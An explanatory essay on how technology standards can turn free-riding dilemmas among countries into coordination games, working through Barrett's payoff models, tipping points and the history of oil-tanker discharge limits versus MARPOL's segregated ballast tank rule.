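# Technology Standards That Turn Cooperation Dilemmas into Coordination Games: Oil Tankers, Ozone and the Case of AI

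## Free riding, coordination and treaties that enforce themselves

A technology standard is a rule that prescribes equipment or design, such as how shipbuilders must lay out the tanks of an oil tanker. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argued that some standards become more attractive to each country as more countries adopt them, and that countries can keep to a treaty built on such a standard even though nobody has the power to enforce it. His main example is MARPOL, the international agreement on pollution from ships, which introduced separate ballast water tanks for oil tankers. A related example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, whose members ban trade in those chemicals with non-members. It is an open question whether standards for AI chips or data centers could help countries keep to limits on the most capable AI systems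 in a similar way.

The argument needs a little game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### A public good with five contributors

A public good is something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. For countries, the usual example is a stable climate. Since no country can be shut out of the benefit, each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding.

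*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) presents a small version. Five countries each decide whether to contribute. Every contribution gives each of the five countries, including the contributor, a benefit of 2. A country that does not contribute keeps 5 for itself.

| How many of the other four contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
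| Payoff from contributing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff from not contributing | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

In every column, a country gets 3 more by not contributing, because it keeps 5 and loses only the 2 that its own contribution would have brought it. Holding back is therefore its best choice whatever the others do. All five can work this out, so none contributes, and each ends up with 5 instead of the 10 it would have had if all had contributed.

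This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. It arises when the amount a country keeps by not contributing (5) is more than the benefit it gets from its own contribution (2) but less than the benefit it gets when everyone contributes (10).

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The only equilibrium here is for nobody to contribute, since a country that starts contributing alone drops from 5 to 2. All five countries would be better off if everybody contributed, but that is not an equilibrium because a country that then stopped would go from 10 to 13.

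### Two equilibria and a tipping point

Barrett and Dannenberg change the payoffs by adding gains from trade. Each country receives 3 for every other country that makes the same choice about whether to join an agreement whose members all contribute.

| How many of the other four join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

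A country's best choice now depends on what the others do. If nobody else joins, a country gets 17 by staying out and 2 by joining. If all the others join, it gets 22 by joining and 13 by staying out. Both "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are Nash equilibria, and all five countries prefer the second. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what enough of the others do.

Economists often draw such games in a diagram that goes back to Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many other countries join, from none to four, and the vertical axis shows the payoff to the country that is deciding. As more countries join, the payoff from joining rises from 2 to 22, while the payoff from staying out falls from 17 to 13. The two lines cross between two and three other participants. This crossing is the tipping point, above which a country does better by joining than by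 staying out. Heal and Kunreuther trace the idea to Schelling's work in the 1970s on how the racial composition of neighborhoods changes. In the same diagram, the lines for the first game are parallel, 3 apart, so that game has no tipping point.

Near the tipping point, whether the group grows or collapses depends on who moves first. Suppose three countries have joined. Each of the two outsiders would gain by joining them (a payoff of 17 rather than 14). But each member has only two fellow members, and would gain by leaving (15 rather than 12). A treaty can remove this difficulty if it binds nobody until enough countries have signed. In the version that Barrett and Dannenberg analyze, a country loses nothing by signing early, because it has no obligations unless enough others sign.

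Joining in this game is a strategic complement, meaning an action that becomes more attractive to each player as more of the others take it. The advantage of joining over staying out rises by 6 with each other member, from −15 with none to 9 with four, and becomes positive at three. In the public goods game it stays at −3 however many others join. A coordination game requires the advantage to change from negative to positive as membership grows, as it does here. Had it risen from −15 to only −1, joining would still have been a strategic complement, but staying out would always have been better.

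Even when a second equilibrium exists, countries may not reach it. Suppose a country has no idea what the four others will do and gives each an even chance of joining. On average two will join, and with these payoffs the country can expect 12 from joining and 15 from staying out, so staying out is safer. Game theorists call an outcome risk-dominant if players reach it when each picks the safer action while unsure what the others will do. Here the risk-dominant outcome is that nobody joins, although all would be better off if everybody did. When payoffs change linearly with the number of countries that join, as they do here, staying out is safer if the tipping point is above half the number of other countries. The tipping point here is two and a half, and half of the four others is two.

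### Why treaties have to enforce themselves

Within a country, the first game has a simple solution. The players sign a contract to contribute, and a court punishes whoever breaks it. No court has that power over governments. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out that an injured country can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or bear the punishment. Countries are also free not to sign a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it must be in countries' own interest to join and obey it.

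Economists usually model treaty-making in three stages, as *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) sets out. First, each country decides independently whether to join. Then the members together choose the contributions that are best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider chooses its contribution for itself. The treaty is self-enforcing if no outsider wants to change its contribution, the members do not want to rewrite their obligations, and no country wants to join or leave.

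In the five-country public goods game, this produces a treaty with three members. Three contributors get 6 each, compared with 5 if no one contributed. Each member has reason to stay, because if one left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing to contribute, so they would stop and all three would get 5. A fourth country would get 8 by joining but gets 11 by staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the treaty has three members however many countries there are, provided there are at least three. With 200 countries and the same payoffs, full cooperation would give each country 400, while the self-enforcing treaty would give its three members 6 each and everyone else 11.

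Treaties on public goods can have more members than the three-member treaty above, but in these models larger treaties tend to achieve less, and cooperation falls furthest short when it would bring the greatest gains. Barrett (1997) gives two examples in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. If contributing costs a country 149 and brings every country 1, a treaty can include all 150 countries, and each gains 1. If contributing costs 4 and brings every country 3, five countries could gain 11 each from full cooperation, but only two of them will contribute. In both examples, and in the three-member treaty, membership is the first whole number above the cost of contributing divided by the benefit it brings to each country. Members of a smaller group would do better to stop contributing, and any additional country would do better to stay out.

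Countries deal with each other year after year and can punish a free rider later, but Barrett argues that with many countries this sustains only modest bargains, because governments can renegotiate. In theory, patient players in a dilemma repeated without end can sustain cooperation in any number, for example by threatening to stop contributing forever once anyone else stops. But once a country has stopped contributing, all of them, including those supposed to punish it, would do better to forget the matter and start again, so the threat does not deter free riding.

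Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that a standard version of the model, in which the cost of contributing rises ever more steeply, also allows at most three members. Real treaties are often much bigger, a mismatch the literature calls the "Paradox of International Agreements". Part of the explanation may be that membership is a poor measure of success. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that free riding can persist even when every country belongs to a treaty, because the members have agreed to do very little. The limit also depends on the model's assumptions, and Harstad describes models in which it is higher, for instance when members can choose how long their agreement lasts. If one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement, under which everybody invests too little in clean technology, so the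 free rider is worse off too. The tendency toward narrow or shallow treaties is therefore a more robust finding than the limit of three, which should not be taken as a forecast.

### Joining a treaty and solving the problem are different games

In the same article, Barrett argued that some international problems need only coordination, but others are prisoners' dilemmas however they are labeled. This was partly a reply to scholars who dismissed free riding as irrelevant because they believed that most international problems need only coordination. The rest of Barrett's argument depends on distinguishing the underlying problem from the participation game, in which countries decide whether to join the treaty that addresses the problem. Participation can be a coordination game while the problem stays a prisoners' dilemma. In Barrett's example, a treaty's members restrict trade with non-signatories.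 Each country then prefers to join if a significant number of others do, but would still rather free ride on the good that the treaty supplies.

The second table is an example of this. It adds trade to the first table and leaves the public good unchanged. Suppose that all five countries have joined and one secretly stops contributing while the others keep trading with it. It gets 13 from the public good and 12 from trade, for a total of 25, while an honest member gets 22. The difference of 3 is the same gain from not contributing as in the first table. The treaty holds because countries outside it lose trade, and if the members stopped restricting that trade, the dilemma would return.

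Barrett considers participation a harder problem than compliance, because a treaty that solves the first also solves the second. The worst that a member can do to the others is to behave as if it had never joined, so a threat strong enough to keep countries from staying out should also keep members from cheating. This reasoning is sound, but only if the other members notice the cheating. The model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* assumes that everyone can observe everyone's actions, and a member who cheats in secret escapes the threat. Inspectors can look at a tanker's tanks when it is in port, but compliance with many other obligations is harder to observe.

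One way to change the participation game is to restrict trade. Another is to choose a technology that costs less or works better for each user as others adopt it. Both aim to give members a benefit that grows as more countries join, though the underlying temptation to free ride remains.

Barrett made the general case for this approach in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016). Using simple game-theoretic models, Barrett concludes that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements to cooperate, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. The need for coordination is sometimes obvious, but sometimes it takes strategic thinking to find a version of the problem that coordination can solve. The outcome may fall short of the ideal, but Barrett thinks it is nearly always better than the alternatives. In *The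 Paris Agreement*, a slide presentation from the same year, Barrett says more bluntly that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", so diplomats should negotiate coordination treaties alongside the Paris climate agreement, for example on shipping, aluminum manufacture and electric cars.

"Very good" is probably too strong. In the three-stage model, treaty members choose together and can commit themselves before outsiders move, and Barrett acknowledges that this assumption secures the better of the two equilibria. Players who must choose without such help do less well. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, conclude from laboratory experiments on a related game that even identical players do not reliably coordinate, and they argue that the problem of cooperation also returns when countries have different interests. The comparative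 claim is easier to defend, because in the first table a country loses 3 by contributing even if it is certain that all the others will contribute, whereas in the second it needs only to expect three others to join for joining to be worthwhile.

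## When a standard pays more as more countries adopt it

*Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (Barrett, 2006) examines whether countries could do better by jointly developing a clean technology and agreeing to adopt it than by promising to cut their emissions. Barrett found that they generally could not, according to the summary in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009). But Barrett found an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become a better choice for each country as more countries adopt them.

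Treaties usually face a trade-off between how many countries join and how much they achieve, as Rubio (2015) notes in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*. Increasing returns at first make cooperation harder. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a "double penalty" on a country that switches alone: it pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others, and it pays far more for the technology than it would if others used it too. Once enough countries have switched, the extra cost shrinks, and the rest may find it worthwhile to follow even though they could still free ride.

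### Barrett's model with ten countries

Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, restate the model for N identical countries. Each country either cuts its emissions by a conventional method, which gets more expensive the further it cuts, or adopts "Technology X", which removes its emissions altogether. Cuts anywhere benefit every country. If k other countries adopt X, a country's own gain from adopting it, compared with using the conventional method, is

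bₓ − (cₓ/N)(N − k) − b²/(2c₀)

The term bₓ is the benefit that each country, including the adopter, gets when one country adopts X. The middle term is the adopter's cost. A country that adopts alone pays cₓ. Each other adopter lowers that cost by cₓ/N, so a country pays only cₓ/N when all the others have adopted.

The last term is what the country gives up by dropping the conventional method. Each unit of conventional cuts gives every country a benefit of b, and cutting q units costs c₀q²/2. A country acting for itself keeps cutting until another unit would cost more than the b it gets back, which happens at q = b/c₀. Its own cuts then bring it b²/c₀ and cost it half of that, leaving a net benefit of b²/(2c₀).

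The gain from adopting is zero at the tipping point:

k* = N × [1 − (bₓ − b²/(2c₀)) / cₓ]

Adoption is a coordination game if a country loses by adopting alone (k = 0) but gains by adopting when all the others have (k = N − 1). A country loses by adopting alone if bₓ − b²/(2c₀) is less than cₓ, and gains by adopting last if the same quantity is more than cₓ/N.

Suppose there are ten countries, bₓ is 3 and b²/(2c₀) is 1. A country that adopts X gets 3 but loses the 1 it was getting from its conventional cuts, so it will adopt if X costs less than 2. Let cₓ be 10, so X costs 10 for a country that adopts alone and 1 less for each other adopter. The last row of the table shows how the gain changes if cₓ is 4.

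| How many of the other nine adopt X | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from adopting X (cₓ = 10) | 11 | 17 | 21 | 27 | 29 |
| Payoff from the conventional method | 19 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 28 |
| Gain from adopting (cₓ = 10) | −8 | −5 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from adopting (cₓ = 4) | −2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If all ten countries adopt X when cₓ is 10, each gets a benefit of 3 from each of the ten adopters and pays 1, for a net payoff of 29. If none adopt, each gets 2 from each of the ten countries' conventional cuts and pays 1 for its own, for a net payoff of 19. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. At these values of bₓ and b²/(2c₀), any cₓ between 2 and 20 produces a coordination game. Below 2, a country would adopt X even if no others did, and above 20, it would refuse even if the other nine had adopted.

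As X spreads, the payoff to non-adopters rises from 19 to 28 because they free ride on the cleaner air that adopters provide. This differs from the trade game in the previous section, where staying out became worse as membership grew. Countries still adopt X because its payoff rises by 2 with each additional adopter, while the payoff from the conventional method rises by only 1.

The tipping point also determines how many defections the arrangement can survive. When cₓ is 10, the tipping point is eight. If one of the ten adopters leaves, the other nine are indifferent between staying and leaving. If two leave, each of the remaining eight has only seven fellow adopters and would do better to leave too. When cₓ is 4, the tipping point is five, and five countries would have to leave before the rest wanted to follow.

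The same arithmetic gives the number of countries that must switch before the rest will follow. Heal and Kunreuther call a group a "tipping set" if it can bring all the others along by switching. Any six countries form such a group when cₓ is 4, but it takes nine when cₓ is 10. *Getting to Zero*, a slide presentation by Barrett (2022), describes a newer version of the model with a three-stage treaty. The treaty's members decide together and switch only if there are enough of them to benefit from switching. In the equilibrium, every country joins and switches.

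Without that joint decision, switching is risky. A country that has no idea what the other nine will do is safer with the conventional method even when cₓ is 4, because the tipping point of five is more than half of the nine other countries. X becomes the safer choice only when cₓ is below about 3.6.

### When the network effect is too weak

In Narita and Wagner's formula, cₓ sets both the cost of X to a lone adopter and how much each further adopter lowers that cost, so a high starting cost always falls steeply as more countries adopt. Barrett's newer version has a separate parameter for the returns to adoption, so one can weaken the network effect without changing the starting cost.

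Suppose X still costs 10 to a country on its own, but each other adopter lowers the cost by 0.5 instead of 1. The gain from adopting now rises from −8 with no other adopters to −3.5 with nine. Adoption is still a strategic complement, but a country always does better by not adopting. The game is still a prisoners' dilemma, because all ten countries would get 24.5 if they all adopted and only 19 if none did, but any one of them could get 28 by switching back to the conventional method while the others kept X. The last country would want to adopt only if each other adopter lowered the cost by more than 0.89.

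Research can sometimes close the gap. If countries spent enough on it to cut the starting cost from 10 to 6, the same weak network effect would reduce the cost to 1.5 with nine other adopters, and the last country would gain 0.5 by joining. A cut to 8 would change nobody's decision. Barrett therefore treats research as a strategic investment, which may be valuable for changing the game as well as for saving money. But he points out that the research can be worth its cost to all the countries together without being worth it to any one of them alone.

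Hoel and de Zeeuw are more optimistic. In their model there are no network effects, each adoption brings every country a benefit of 1, and research lowers the cost of adopting. If the countries fund enough research to bring that cost down to 1, each is willing to adopt because its own benefit covers the cost. Suppose this takes 50 in research funding, split equally among ten countries. Each country then receives benefits of 10, pays 5 for research and 1 for the technology, and is left with 4. If one country withheld its 5, the research would fall short, nobody would adopt, and that country would end up with nothing. Everybody paying is therefore an equilibrium, but so is nobody paying. Hoel and de Zeeuw also show that a large coalition can sometimes improve on the equilibrium in which everybody pays.

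This works because every contribution is decisive, which depends on everyone knowing how much research will be enough. Hoel and de Zeeuw leave uncertainty out of their model. A government that thought the real figure might be 40 or 70 would have less reason to believe that its own contribution of 5 made the difference.

### Compatibility, scale and exclusion

Barrett's favorite example of a standard that spread is the catalytic converter, a device that cleans car exhaust and works only with unleaded gasoline. *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* (Barrett 2002) gives several reasons why country after country came to require it. Three of them are ways that adoption by some countries can make adoption more attractive to others.

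Compatibility between users can make a standard more valuable as more countries adopt it. If a neighboring country requires catalytic converters, gas stations near the border will stock unleaded gasoline for visiting cars, and requiring converters at home becomes cheaper. *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (2026) treats a 1985 paper by the economists Katz and Shapiro as the foundation of research on network effects. Katz and Shapiro distinguished direct network effects from indirect ones, which arise in markets with two sides, such as cars and fuel stations. Drivers of cars with converters help one another mainly by making it worthwhile for stations to sell unleaded gasoline. Barrett expected similar effects for electric vehicles, through charging outlets and replacement batteries, and for hydrogen-powered container ships, which need ports that supply hydrogen.

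Adoption by others can also lower costs by increasing the scale of production. Makers of converters and unleaded gasoline learned by producing more of them, and both became cheaper. For solar panels, Kavlak and colleagues, whose estimates Barrett cites, attribute 22% of the fall in cost to economies of scale, 7% to learning by doing and 59% to research. Scale depends on how much people buy, so a few large markets may provide most of it while dozens of small ones add little. The model doesn't capture this because all its countries are the same size.

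The third source is exclusion. A country that requires converters in every car sold on its territory shuts out manufacturers that don't fit them. Barrett calls such rules automatic trade restrictions, easy to enforce and acceptable under World Trade Organization rules because they treat domestic and foreign makers alike. Manufacturers that don't fit converters lose more sales as more markets impose the rule, although exclusion doesn't make the converters themselves cheaper or better. Exclusion therefore makes joining a strategic complement, but unlike compatibility and scale, it is not a network effect in the strict sense. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members also relies on exclusion.

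Shared research can also discourage countries from leaving a technology agreement. In Rubio's model, members pool all their research, while outsiders get only part of it, so a country that leaves has to spend more on its own research. Full membership can therefore hold even when the gains from cooperation are large, provided that emissions cause severe damage and not too much of the research leaks out.

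These benefits last under different conditions. Compatibility helps as long as others keep using the technology. Know-how from large-scale production mostly remains even if some users give up the technology, but latecomers benefit from it as much as pioneers, which is a reason to wait. Exclusion requires somebody to keep turning away ships, goods or customers, at some cost to themselves. The categories also overlap. Narita and Wagner count the tanker standard as a network externality because the equipment is worth more as more ports comply with the treaty, but this effect may be closer to exclusion.

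Catalytic converters are weak evidence that standards can overcome free riding. They remove pollutants such as carbon monoxide, which mostly harm people in the country where the cars are driven, so each government had a reason to require converters whatever the others did. Barrett also mentions that voters dislike having weaker protection than people abroad, a reason that has little to do with technology. Converters show that a product standard can spread between countries, but not that it would spread if its benefits went mainly to other countries.

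### When adoption takes time

In Barrett's 2006 model, all countries choose once. Narita and Wagner ask what happens if some can adopt only later. Suppose that, of the ten countries with cₓ at 4, four front-runners can adopt X now and six followers can adopt it only in a second period, whose payoffs count for 90% as much. Compared with using the conventional method throughout, each front-runner loses 0.8 in the first period, since it has only three fellow adopters. If all the followers then adopt, it gains 1.6 in the second period and ends up 0.64 ahead after discounting. If none do, it loses another 0.8 and ends up 1.52 behind.

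The followers face their own coordination game. Even after the front-runners have adopted, a follower gains 1.6 if the other five followers adopt and loses 0.4 if they do not. The front-runners therefore have to guess whether the followers will adopt before deciding whether to adopt themselves. A promise from the followers would remove this uncertainty, but governments find it hard to bind their successors for decades. Narita and Wagner suggest that this may be why the Kyoto Protocol's first commitments covered only five years.

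In a longer version of the model, countries can switch to X or back again in any period. Switching costs more when many countries do it at once, because the firms that supply and install the equipment have limited capacity. This discourages countries from all waiting to switch at the last moment. Narita and Wagner find that when countries are impatient or switching is very expensive, the outcome depends on the share of countries already using X. If that share is above the tipping point, all countries eventually adopt X, and if it is below, all eventually abandon it. The tipping point is 80% when cₓ is 10 and 50% when cₓ is 4. Both figures would be half as high if countries took into account how much each adopter saves the others.

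When countries are patient and switching is fairly cheap, there is a range of starting points from which the standard can either spread to every country or disappear, depending on what countries expect. Countries that expect the others to adopt find it worthwhile to adopt too, which makes the expectation come true. Expecting the others not to adopt is self-fulfilling in the same way.

This second pattern occurs when δ² < 4cₓ/F, where δ is the rate at which countries discount the future and F measures how steeply the cost of switching rises. If a tenth of all countries switch in the same period, each pays F/10. With cₓ at 10 and a discount rate of 5% per period, F would have to be above 16,000 for history alone to determine the outcome. Each country in that tenth would then pay 1,600 to switch, although universal adoption is worth only 29 per period. For countries this patient, expectations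 have some influence at almost any plausible switching cost. But they matter only within a range of adoption levels around the tipping point, and that range may not extend down to zero, so optimism may not be enough to launch a technology that nobody uses yet.

Narita and Wagner conclude that long-term goals, such as limiting global warming to 2°C, can help by giving countries a reason to expect that others will adopt. Barrett has little faith in collective goals. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, but Barrett notes that by 2004 they had risen by 32%. The two views can be reconciled, because cutting emissions was a prisoners' dilemma, in which a country has no reason to act even if it is sure that others will. A goal can tip a country's decision only where adoption is already a coordination game. Narita and Wagner's argument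 is theoretical, and they offer no data on whether goals have ever done this.

### What countries give up by relying on a standard

The technology that spreads may not be the one that would do the most good. Suppose a rival to X, technology Z, also removes pollution already in the air. Each adoption brings every country a benefit of 4 and costs the adopter 3.5, however many others use Z. If all ten countries adopted Z, each would get 36.5, compared with 29 from X. But a country that adopts Z gains 4, pays 3.5 and gives up the 1 it was getting from its conventional cuts, so it ends up 0.5 worse off whatever the others do. Countries would therefore free ride on a treaty requiring Z, and X would be the better choice for negotiators who cannot enforce a treaty. In Barrett's newer version of the model, too, a switch by all countries can leave them better off than without a treaty but worse off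 than if they cooperated fully in cutting emissions.

Economists call such a solution second-best because it is the best available under a constraint that nobody can remove, in this case the lack of enforcement. Stavins and Barrett, in *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, found that the treaty designs that would reduce emissions most cheaply are unlikely to attract many countries or keep them in compliance, while the designs likely to do so are expensive for what they achieve.

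Insisting on the cheapest approach can even leave every country worse off. Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, simulates 100 countries that can either cut their emissions or pay for machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. In one simulation, with a separate treaty for each method, three countries sign the emissions treaty and cut until another unit would cost 3, while 80 sign the air capture treaty and pay 79.5 per unit. This is wasteful, because countries could replace some of the air capture with cheaper emission cuts. But a single treaty requiring this would demand such deep cuts that members would leave, and only the three-country emissions treaty would survive. The average payoff is 269 with both treaties and a little over 100 without the one on air capture, though both are far below the 5,205 that each country would get from full cooperation. Air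 capture has no network effect in this model, but a technology standard involves the same trade-off between keeping costs low and getting more countries to take part.

A standard also requires governments to choose a technology, and they may choose badly. Barrett replies that markets do not reliably choose the right standard either, and that governments should work with industry to set one.

Lock-in is harder to avoid, because it comes from the same property that makes the standard self-enforcing. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) contains a simple model of it. A good technology is worth 1 to each user if everybody uses it, and a wasteful one is worth, say, 0.8. If everybody currently uses the wasteful technology, more than 40% of them have to switch before the others gain by following, and any smaller group will switch back. A clean technology has to overcome this barrier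 to displace a dirty one, and once it is the standard, the same barrier makes it hard for a better technology to replace it.

Barrett thinks some lock-in is inevitable with or without a treaty, since the existing network of gas stations already holds back cars that run on anything else. Countries can lower the cost of a standard by applying it only to new equipment, so owners do not have to scrap power plants or vehicles early. The old equipment then stays in use for years, and Barrett says governments would need to offer further incentives to stop owners from running it longer than they otherwise would.

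## Oil tankers: why the ballast tank standard succeeded where discharge limits had failed

From the 1920s to the 1960s, governments tried to limit how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. In the 1970s, with MARPOL, they began to prescribe equipment as well, and shipowners largely complied. Perhaps, as Barrett's theory suggests, the equipment became more attractive to owners as more ports required it. There are also simpler explanations, such as that an inspector can see whether a ship has the required ballast tanks.

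### How oil gets into ballast water

Most tankers carry oil in one direction and return empty. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports research that attributes around three quarters or more of tankers' empty miles to trade imbalances, since a few regions produce oil and many consume it. An empty tanker is too light to sail safely, so it takes on seawater as ballast. *An Economic Analysis of Controls on the Discharge of Oil at Sea* (Heaver and Waters, 1974) reports that in good seas the ballast needed is 20% of the weight the ship can carry, and in rough seas about 50%. Tankers at the time usually had clean ballast tanks for only about 10%. The rest of the water went into the cargo tanks, where it mixed with oil left on the walls and around the pumps. Crews also washed the tanks with seawater, which produced more oily water. The cheapest way to dispose of it was to dump it far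 out at sea.

About 0.4% of a tanker's cargo stays behind after unloading, or 400 tons of oil per voyage for an average tanker (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*). Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist at the University of Oregon, estimates that tankers were discharging a million tons or more each year, twice as much as accidents put into the sea and about a quarter of oil pollution from all sources. The oil could drift a long way before it killed seabirds or washed up on beaches, although scientists disagreed about how much lasting harm it did.

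Crews can keep most of this oil out of the sea with a procedure called load on top. They pump the dirty water into one tank, wait for the oil to rise, and drain the water from below. They then load the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. The procedure needs no separate ballast tanks, but someone has to watch the draining water and stop before oil flows out. The leftover oil also takes up between 0.4% and more than 1% of the ship's cargo capacity, and the refinery has to accept some salt water with its oil.

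Segregated ballast tanks (SBT) carry only ballast water, so the water never mixes with oil. MARPOL requires them to be large enough to keep the propeller submerged and the ship low in the water, with a draft of at least 8 meters for a tanker 300 meters long. The crew may put extra ballast in the cargo tanks only in severe weather. SBT do not remove the need to wash the cargo tanks, so MARPOL also prescribes crude oil washing, which cleans them with the cargo itself instead of seawater. Crude oil dissolves much of the sludge, so less of it stays behind.

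### Half a century of discharge limits

The first international conference on the problem met in 1926 and reached an agreement that nobody signed. Governments negotiated another in 1935, but it never entered into force. A third, in 1954, did, and governments amended it in 1962 and 1969. Barrett concludes that the 1954 treaty had no effect and that the amendments made little difference, because nobody could enforce them.

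The discharge limits probably failed because violations were hard to prove. As amended in 1962, the 1954 treaty prohibited tankers from discharging mixtures containing at least 100 parts of oil per million within 50 or 100 miles of various coasts and in certain seas, such as the Baltic. To prove a violation, someone had to catch a tanker discharging in one of these areas and show that the mixture contained that much oil.

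The 1969 amendments allowed for the oil that load on top would still leave in the water. A moving tanker more than 50 miles from land could discharge up to 60 liters of oil per mile, but no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole ballast voyage. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons and has 400 tons of residue, the voyage limit is under 7 tons. The per-mile limit alone would have let the same ship discharge all 400 tons in under 8,000 miles, so the voyage limit was the main restriction.

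Discharge limits also failed for reasons other than weak enforcement. The 1962 amendments prohibited large new ships from discharging any oil at all, but Heaver and Waters report that this was technically impossible. Few ports had facilities to receive oily water, and equipment on board was primitive. The 1969 amendments needed acceptance by 32 countries, but only 20 had accepted them by November 1973. Some of the others were holding out for a complete ban. Barrett's history therefore includes agreements that countries never joined and rules that ships could not follow, as well as the enforcement problem of rules that ships could break without anyone noticing.

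### What MARPOL required

Governments negotiated MARPOL in 1973 and revised it in 1978, before it had entered into force. The preamble to the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973* (1973) sets the goal of eliminating intentional pollution by oil completely. The treaty kept the discharge limits of 1969 and tightened them near the coast, where any discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. It also added rules on equipment, which Mitchell summarizes by the date when a large tanker was built:

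| Large tankers built | Equipment required |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | SBT or crude oil washing |
| 1980 to 1982 | SBT |
| After 1982 | SBT and crude oil washing |

The 1973 version required SBT only on new tankers above 70,000 deadweight tons, a measure of the weight a ship can carry. The 1978 revision lowered the threshold to 20,000 tons for later ships, according to *Tank Vessel Design, Operation, and Regulation*, a 1991 study by the US National Academies. The revision also required the tanks to be placed along the sides and bottom of the ship, where they give the cargo some protection in a collision or grounding.

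MARPOL could enter into force only after at least 15 countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage had joined. It did so in October 1983, and its requirement for segregated ballast tanks (SBT) applied to ships that were by then nearly four years old. Anyone who ordered a tanker in 1979 had to decide whether to install the tanks without knowing whether or when the treaty would become binding. Since tankers last 15 to 30 years, the owner also had to guess what ports would require in the 1990s.

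By Mitchell's figures, segregated ballast tanks (SBT) added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. That is about $33,000 per voyage before interest, assuming eight voyages a year for 20 years. Careful operation could instead save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping states therefore objected to the equipment rules as a needless expense, and oil companies preferred the discharge limits.

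Crews had to be told to operate carefully even though it saved money, perhaps partly because the savings went to the oil companies that owned the cargo. Many of the tankers were run by independent shipowners. Mitchell notes that the companies especially favored the limit for the whole voyage because it forced those shipowners to keep oil they would otherwise have dumped. Independent owners who complied gave up time and cargo space for their customers' benefit.

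### One fleet under two rules

MARPOL contained both kinds of rule, so Mitchell could compare them directly. *Regime Design Matters* reports "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment requirement than with the limits on discharges. Breaking either rule could be profitable. Both applied to the same countries over the same period, so neither differences between countries nor a general rise in environmental concern can explain the gap.

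Mitchell's explanation starts with how easily others can see a violation. Aircraft and naval patrols looked for illegal discharges, but the ocean is large and a discharge leaves little evidence. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could enforce the limit for the whole voyage, since a tanker that arrives with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue. But this relied on the countries loading the oil to police their customers' ships. An inspector in any port, or anyone who visits the shipyard, can check whether a tanker has segregated ballast tanks.

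Penalties differed too. If a tanker discharged more than 60 liters of oil per mile, only the country where it was registered (its flag state) could prosecute. Many shipowners register their ships in countries where they have few other ties, and those countries have little reason to pursue them. A port that found a tanker without the required equipment could detain it until it no longer threatened the sea. The port didn't need the flag state's help to do this, and detention is a serious penalty because an idle tanker costs its owner money every day.

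The equipment rules also relied on people who already inspected ships for other reasons. Classification societies are private bodies that set construction standards for ships and survey them at regular intervals. A ship needs their approval to get favorable insurance rates, and many flag states also pay them to carry out official inspections. Governments could add SBT to this system at little cost. To evade the rule, an owner would have needed the cooperation of a builder, and usually a classification society, before the ship had carried any oil.

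Mitchell's last reason is that the equipment prevents violations, while fines only deter them. A captain can decide on every voyage whether to dump oily ballast, so discharge limits have to deter violations thousands of times a year. A tanker's owner decides only once whether to install segregated ballast tanks (SBT), and after that the crew has little to gain from putting ballast in the cargo tanks.

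This is strong evidence that the kind of rule mattered, but weaker evidence about which of these reasons mattered most, because the discharge limits and the ballast tank standard differed in all these ways at once.

Although compliance was high, only about 35% of the world's tankers above 10,000 tons had SBT in 1990, seven years after MARPOL entered into force, according to the National Academies. Many of the others were too old or too small for the requirement to apply. The standard spread mainly through new ships, as owners replaced old ones.

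Segregated ballast tanks also had drawbacks. They take up space that could hold cargo, so builders made tankers deeper, which in many designs increased the likely oil spill from a grounding by up to 90%. Heaver and Waters objected to blanket rules. They argued that the best level of control depends on the route and the volume of trade, and that it can be cheaper to equip only part of the fleet. They had a good case on cost alone, but a port can check whether a ship has the tanks far more easily than it can work out whether the ship's routes justify them.

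### Why more ports make the standard more attractive

Mitchell's comparison explains why ships complied, but Barrett also wants to explain why countries took part. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett (2005) argues that a treaty has to "restructure the underlying game". Whether a tanker treaty can do this depends on the interests of shipowners and of the countries whose ports the tankers visit.

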